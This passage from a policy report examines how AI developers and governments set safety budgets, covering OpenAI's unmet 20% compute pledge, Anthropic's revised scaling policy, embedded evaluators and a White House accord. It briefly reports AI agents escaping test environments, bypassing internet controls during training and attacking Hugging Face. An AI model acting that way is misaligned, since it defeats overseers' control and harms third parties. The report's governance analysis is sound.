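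Other proposals handle state law differently. Anthropic's draft would override some state rules on the same three subjects, although the company wrote in June that states should keep full authority "absent a strong federal law". *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a draft by Senate negotiators that would also override state laws, while imposing a duty of care on AI companies and letting Washington block unsafe models. Under ARI's blueprint, meeting a federal requirement would satisfy a state one only if the federal rule covered the same conduct and was at least as protective. Trahan's rewrite reportedly moves towards this by overriding only weaker state laws.

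Even if Congress passes nothing, a state ceiling would still face the objection that it burdens commerce between states. California could stop a company from training above a limit within its borders, but the company could move the run to Texas. The state could instead ban the sale of any model trained above the limit, wherever the training took place. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court rejected a challenge to a similar California ban on selling pork from pigs kept in very small spaces, including pork from other states. Developers could argue that their case was different by showing that a sales ban favoured Californian companies or imposed much heavier costs on other states, but a rule that treated every seller alike would have a good chance of surviving.

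## How AI companies set their own budgets, and how public budgeting differs

No law in force appears to set how much a developer must spend on safety, so each company's executives decide how much compute and how many people safety work gets. Outsiders rarely learn how they decide. The best-documented case is OpenAI in 2023 and 2024, because people who knew one of its safety teams described the process to a journalist after the team broke up.

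### Dividing chips and people

According to *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024), OpenAI gave each team a compute budget and reassessed it every quarter. Between reviews, a team with a new project could ask for "flex" compute, or chip time beyond its budget, but senior executives could refuse. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, told the safety team when its requests were refused. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, was among those involved in the decisions.

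Safety work competes for chips with the next model's training run, experiments to improve later models, and paying customers. When every chip is busy, a company has to postpone other work to make room for a safety project. Suppose a developer has 35,000 chips on its main training run, and the safety team asks for 4,000 of them for six weeks to investigate a strange result. Renting that many chips at $2 an hour each would cost about $8 million. Taking them from the main run would delay it by about five days. If each week of delay costs $50 million in lost sales, the request would cost about $34 million, more than four times the rental price. The executives can estimate those lost sales, but they can't estimate the cost of an accident that the team might prevent.

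Outside money would not necessarily help, because the team needs chips connected to the company's unreleased models, and only the company can provide those. The team therefore depends on someone senior to argue for it. Kahn's sources said the OpenAI team had one such person, and its requests had little chance once he was gone.

Executives can reassign staff as quickly as they can reallocate chips. But researchers can quit, and at least six other safety researchers left OpenAI in the months before and after the team ended. Departures like these alert the public, though the company also loses the people most likely to object next time.

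### The 20% pledge

In July 2023 OpenAI created its superalignment team to work out how people could control AI much more intelligent than themselves. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's co-founder and chief scientist, and Jan Leike led the team, which had four years to solve the problem. In *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), OpenAI promised that during those four years it would put "20% of the compute we've secured to date" into work on that problem.

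Those words don't specify the amount. One of Kahn's sources said that OpenAI never told the team whether it meant 20% each year, 5% a year for four years, or 1 or 2% at first and most of the rest in the fourth year. Suppose OpenAI had secured 50,000 chips by July 2023. Running a fifth of them for four years would provide about 350 million chip-hours, worth $700 million at $2 an hour. At 5% a year the team would get a quarter of that, so the 20% and 5% readings differ by about $525 million.

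The percentage also applied only to compute that OpenAI had secured by July 2023. If the company's total compute then grew fourfold a year, the chips set aside would fall from 20% of the total to 5% after one year and 1.25% after two.

OpenAI also did not promise the compute to the team alone. It called the team its "chief basic research bet" and expected many other teams to contribute, so it could have counted the compute they used towards the 20%. It could not fairly have counted its existing work on making ChatGPT safer, because it said the new team's work was in addition to that existing work.

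Half a dozen people told Kahn that the team never received anything close to 20%, on any reading of the pledge, and that executives routinely refused its requests for flex compute. The New Yorker later reported, according to Tech Brew, that the team got around 1 to 2%, on OpenAI's oldest hardware. Getting 1 or 2% in the early years would have been consistent with the loosest reading of the pledge if OpenAI had supplied the rest in the fourth year, but the team did not last that long.

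Kahn's sources were anonymous, and the project's collapse may have biased their memories of how it was treated. But Leike made the same complaint under his own name, writing that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". The sources disagreed mainly about when the shortage started. Five said it worsened after November 2023, when OpenAI's board, with Sutskever's vote, fired the chief executive, Sam Altman, and then had to take him back. Another said the team had been short of compute from the beginning.

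Sutskever never returned to work after Altman did, and OpenAI announced his departure in May 2024. Leike announced his resignation two days later. OpenAI then told the rest of their team, which had numbered about 25, that it was disbanding the group and reassigning them. The team had published some research, including experiments in which a weaker model controlled a stronger one, but lacked the compute for its more ambitious ideas.

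OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's requests for comment. Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president, publicly thanked Leike and wrote that OpenAI needed to "keep elevating our safety work". They emphasized testing models under development more than theorizing about how to make later ones safe.

Goldman (2024) cites a Bloomberg report that OpenAI would fold the team into its broader research. Holmes, in *Why OpenAI's Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea*, suggested this might help but granted that critics had good reason for doubt. Safety researchers who work beside the people training a model may have more influence on it than a separate team would. But dissolving the team also removed the only compute budget that anyone could have compared with the pledge.

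Nobody had a good legal claim to the missing compute. In American contract law, a promise usually binds only if the other side gives something in return, and the public had given nothing. Someone who relies on a promise can sometimes enforce it anyway. The announcement also invited researchers to apply for jobs, so a researcher who left a good job to join the team might have tried this. But she would have needed to show that the promise was clear and definite, and even the team did not know how to calculate the 20%.

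The people who knew most about the company had reason to keep quiet, because OpenAI required departing employees to sign agreements that let it take back their shares if they criticised it. Altman said he had not known about the provision, that OpenAI had never enforced it, and that the company was changing its paperwork.

In public budgeting terms, OpenAI's 20% pledge worked like an authorisation, and its quarterly compute budgets worked like appropriations. Congress can also authorise a large sum and then provide less, but appropriations are public, so anyone can compare the two figures. OpenAI's quarterly budgets were private, and the public learned of the gap only after ten months, when several anonymous sources disclosed it.

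### Boards, foundations and investors

A company's directors can demand a larger safety budget and replace a chief executive who refuses, but that power has practical limits. OpenAI's board used its authority to fire Altman in November 2023, but the staff rebelled, and several of the directors who had voted to remove him lost their seats instead. Altman's allies have since filled the board, according to Tech Brew.

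A charity, the OpenAI Foundation, controls OpenAI's business, which became a public benefit corporation in October 2025. Directors of such a company must consider a stated public purpose as well as profit. Under terms OpenAI agreed with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, the foundation appoints the company's directors, and its safety committee can require safeguards or stop a model's release. The terms do not fix a share of compute for safety. The committee could probably insist on more compute for a particular safeguard, but it would first have to learn that the safeguard needed it.

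Anthropic, also a public benefit corporation, has a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members have no financial stake in the company and help choose its directors. In April 2026, Anthropic gave the trust the power to request outside reviews of the company's risk reports and approve the reviewers. It also promised the trust regular briefings. These changes let the trust learn more about safety at Anthropic, but they do not let it set the budget.

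Investors have the most influence before they invest. A fund could make a billion-dollar investment conditional on a minimum safety budget and a right to inspect the accounts. Afterward, investors depend mostly on their votes. Delaware law lets shareholders sue if the directors of a public benefit corporation fail to balance profit against its public purpose, but in an unlisted company the plaintiffs must own at least 2% of the shares. At a company worth $500 billion, that means $10 billion of stock. Once the company is listed on a stock exchange, $2 million of stock is enough. Courts also give directors wide discretion, and would be unlikely to rule that safety should have had 10% of the compute instead of 5%.

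### Promises to pause

Anthropic made the best-known promise to limit its own development. In its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, it promised to have stricter safeguards ready when a model reached certain levels of ability, such as being able to help someone make a biological weapon. PC Gamer quotes the original commitment to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if the company's safety procedures fell behind. A pause would have had a similar effect to a compute ceiling, except that the limit depended on Anthropic's own judgment of what its models could do.

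On 24 February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy and dropped the promise. Anthropic (2026) wrote that its tests had not given the clear answers the policy needed. Its models could pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing those tests did not prove that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial was also inconclusive, and more powerful models exist by the time such trials finish. Anthropic also complained that governments had moved slowly, and argued that one company could not provide the strongest safeguards alone. It cited a report by the research organisation RAND, which judged protection against the most capable state hackers to be "currently not possible".

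In its new policy, Anthropic separates what it will do whatever its rivals do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It also publishes safety goals, which it calls "nonbinding but publicly-declared", and grades its own progress towards them. It promises a risk report every three to six months, with outside review in some circumstances.

Mowshowitz, the blogger who criticised Anthropic's draft bill under the name thezvi, writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders concluded Anthropic had broken its commitments. Anthropic had always kept the right to revise the policy, and it explained the change openly before reaching the levels at which it expected to be unable to comply. That is better than breaking a rule in secret. But it also means that Anthropic dropped its promise to pause before the promise had forced a pause, and the promise was worth having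 because it could force one.

Anthropic says the old policy pushed the company to develop the filters against chemical and biological weapons that it introduced in May 2025, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar policies within months of the first version. A voluntary rule can therefore change behaviour when complying is not too burdensome.

Companies have also paused training when no rule required it. In *Path to Astra* (September 2026), OpenAI reported that after its agents attacked Hugging Face, it suspended some training of its latest models for two weeks and delayed its largest planned reinforcement learning run until 28 August. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) describes a pause of several weeks in its riskier training environments. On 20 September, an OpenAI agent bypassed internet controls during training. By 25 September, according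 to the Press Trust of India, the company had announced a much wider pause for its most capable models.

These pauses probably cost the companies a good deal, and no frontier AI law obliged them to stop. They are evidence that companies can show restraint despite competition. But each pause followed an accident, and the companies chose how long to wait. OpenAI said it would resume training when it was confident in its additional safeguards, a test that nobody outside OpenAI could apply.

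### Evaluators inside the companies

Outside evaluators could tell the public whether a company's claims about itself are true. In September 2026, Anthropic promised to let some of them work inside the company, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same, with "employee-like access". The companies have since kept these promises to different degrees.

On 15 October Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving such access to METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that six METR employees have office space, company computers and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They are not allowed to see customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings, though it can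 require narrow redactions, which METR can question in public. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access so far, and those in the lowest of its three tiers need the company's approval to publish.

OpenAI announced its own programme with METR and three other organisations on 16 November, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. One of them, Apollo Research, will have six people at OpenAI for four months to look for signs that models try to undermine human control, according to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's own tests for behaviour such as deception.

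Apollo's contract has some useful protections. OpenAI cannot remove a finding just because it is unfavourable, and Apollo can tell readers how any redaction affects its conclusions. But Apollo may publish what it learns from employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm, Apollo can report the refusal.

Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, criticised the limits on conversations with staff. She told Boise State Public Radio (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that only two of the four organisations seemed free to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI answered that no standards for such work exist yet, that it expects to deepen these relationships, and that evaluators can ask to speak to people not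 on its approved list. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of organisations but concluded that the terms fall short of Altman's promise. The terms do fall short, because an employee could ordinarily talk to a colleague without the company confirming the conversation.

Neither company has announced that evaluators will check its safety budget. The evaluators' published tasks concern how models behave and whether safeguards work. Anthropic also lists compute among the subjects it considers too commercially sensitive to disclose fully to the public, so METR may be able to learn how much of Anthropic's compute goes to safety but not to publish the figure. A company could still miss a similar 20% pledge today, and no evaluator would be responsible for checking.

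The companies also choose their own evaluators. Mowshowitz relays a report that OpenAI had considered buying one of the four, Goodfire, for more than $5 billion, and that Goodfire declined. An evaluator that might sell itself to the company it examines has a reason to stay on good terms with it.

### The White House accord

The evaluators' work also helps the companies meet a promise to the government. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The one-page document is voluntary, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). Each company agreed to monitor its models during training and use, to have an internal team check that the controls work, and to bring in an independent auditor or evaluator. An independent committee of each company's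 board would receive the results and make sure the company fixed any problems.

The board committee is the most useful part of the accord for budgeting, since directors who receive an auditor's report can ask the chief executive why the safety team lacks the chips to act on it. But the companies did not promise any amount of money or compute. The accord also lets them choose their auditors and testing methods, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. Two companies could therefore both comply even if one spent ten times as much as the other.

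ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI as saying that its new assessments support its commitments under the accord. Mowshowitz thinks the assessments plausibly satisfy the accord, though not Altman's earlier pledge. A company that has made several voluntary promises can choose which of them to measure itself against.

The signatories accepted in the accord that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" (quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*). Trump has since set up a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy, with a report on AI's risks and opportunities due around the start of February 2027.

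### Public and private budgets compared

The table compares a developer's control of its own safety budget with Congress's control of a federal programme. It leaves out laws that bind developers directly, which work differently from both.

| | Developer's own budget | Federal programme |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Executives, under the board | Congress and the president, then the agency within the limits they set |
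| What is published | Whatever the company chooses, plus documents the law requires | Requests, bills, votes, committee reports and most spending |
| How long a commitment lasts | Until the company changes its mind | Usually one fiscal year, sometimes several |
| How it can change | An internal decision, within days | A new law, or a shift within an account, often with notice to Congress |
| Who audits it | Company staff and evaluators the company selects | GAO and each agency's inspector general |
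| Who can sue | The other party to a contract, some shareholders, or a government that alleges deception | People with a legal right to payment, some grant recipients and GAO's head, but seldom the general public |

Speed is the main argument for letting companies set their own budgets. The president's February budget request covers a fiscal year that ends 20 months later. A company that reassesses its compute every quarter would do so six times in that period. It can stop a training run on the day it finds a problem and move chips to a safety question that nobody foresaw when the year began. CAISI's funding, by contrast, did not change for three years.

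Companies also know their systems better than any legislature could. Anthropic's laboratory trial shows how quickly evidence about a model can go out of date, and an appropriations committee would receive that evidence later than the developer. If Congress decided which safety experiments a developer should run, it would often fund research on outdated problems.

But a company can know about a danger and not act on it. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs that its agents were escaping their test environment before they attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI defends its conduct, and no court has tested the allegation. The allegation still illustrates the ordinary risk of private budgeting, which is that the people who see the first warning are also the ones who would have to delay a product because of it.

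A company can also change its own rules after failing to meet them. In October 2024 Anthropic disclosed that it had finished a set of safety tests three days after its own three-month deadline. It then extended the deadline to six months to avoid rushed, lower-quality tests. Its reason was sensible, and it deserves credit for admitting so small a lapse. A federal agency that missed a deadline set by Congress could not extend it without a new law.

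The strongest argument for a legislature is that it can bind every competitor at once. Anthropic's explanation for its February rewrite supports this, because the company wrote that some safeguards may be impossible without collective action.

Publicity also helps protect public budgets. A member of Congress who wants to cut CAISI's budget has to put a lower number in a bill, where Representative Zoe Lofgren or a journalist can find it, whereas executives can refuse a safety team's request for chips without telling anyone outside the company.

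Legislatures can break promises too, by leaving a programme such as CalCompute unfunded, and the president may refuse to spend what Congress provides. A safety researcher at a rich developer with a sympathetic chief executive is probably better off than one waiting for a federal grant. If the chief executive is unsympathetic, public budgeting protects safety research better, provided the money arrives.

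Company and public budgeting therefore suit different decisions. Companies should choose the experiments and be free to stop a dangerous run at once, because both depend on speed and inside knowledge. But they are poor judges of the minimum safety budget, since they save money by setting it low.

### Contracts, charters and published promises

A company can make its own promise harder to abandon, most directly by signing a contract. OpenAI could have signed an agreement with a university to provide 2,500 chips' worth of computing every year for four years, with a cash payment for any shortfall. The university could then have sued for the computing or its value, and an auditor could have counted the hours. To write such a contract, OpenAI would also have had to decide in 2023 what the 20% meant.

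A contract's weakness is that the two parties can agree to change it. A university that hopes to get more computing from a developer next year may not insist on everything it was promised this year, and the public would have no say. An evaluator that needs the developer's permission to return may be just as reluctant to insist. The developer should therefore give the right to enforce the promise to someone who wants nothing more from the developer, or publish the terms so that outsiders notice a change.

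A corporate charter lasts longer than a company policy, because amending it normally takes a vote of the board and the shareholders. A developer could write a minimum safety share into its charter, or require a trust's consent before executives reduced the share. Anthropic issued four versions of its scaling policy between February and May 2026, and it could hardly have amended its charter so often. But a bad definition of safety work would also be hard to fix in a charter, so a charter is better suited to the procedure for changing the safety share than to the share itself.

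The law can also entitle others to rely on a company's published promises. The Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive consumers, and has long done so when firms broke their own privacy policies. Attorney General Bonta is attempting something similar in California. On 16 November he sued OpenAI for creating a public nuisance and violating the state's Unfair Competition Law, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that he calls the company's safety promises deceptive and wants a judge to order changes and make OpenAI give up profits from its allegedly risky practices. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified.

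If Bonta wins on the deception claim, voluntary safety promises will carry a legal risk in the state where OpenAI and Anthropic are based. That should make companies more careful to keep their promises, but it may also make them promise less. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI said it was "investing significantly more" in its ability to intervene when models misbehave (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, 2026). A prosecutor could have checked a pledge of 20% against the company's records, if the company had defined it, but would find it much harder to prove that an increase was not significant.

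California's SB 53 reduces this problem by requiring large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, so they cannot avoid liability by staying silent. A developer still decides how much to promise, and it can change its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Anthropic meets such requirements through documents that include a separate Frontier Compliance Framework, so a goal in its scaling policy does not automatically become a legal duty.

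A legislature could close part of that gap without choosing a safety percentage. It could require each large developer to publish the share of its compute it will give to safety over the coming year, using a common definition, and to report afterwards what it gave. A company could still choose 2%, but customers, employees and investors would see the figure, and the company would have to explain in public if it gave the safety team only 1%.
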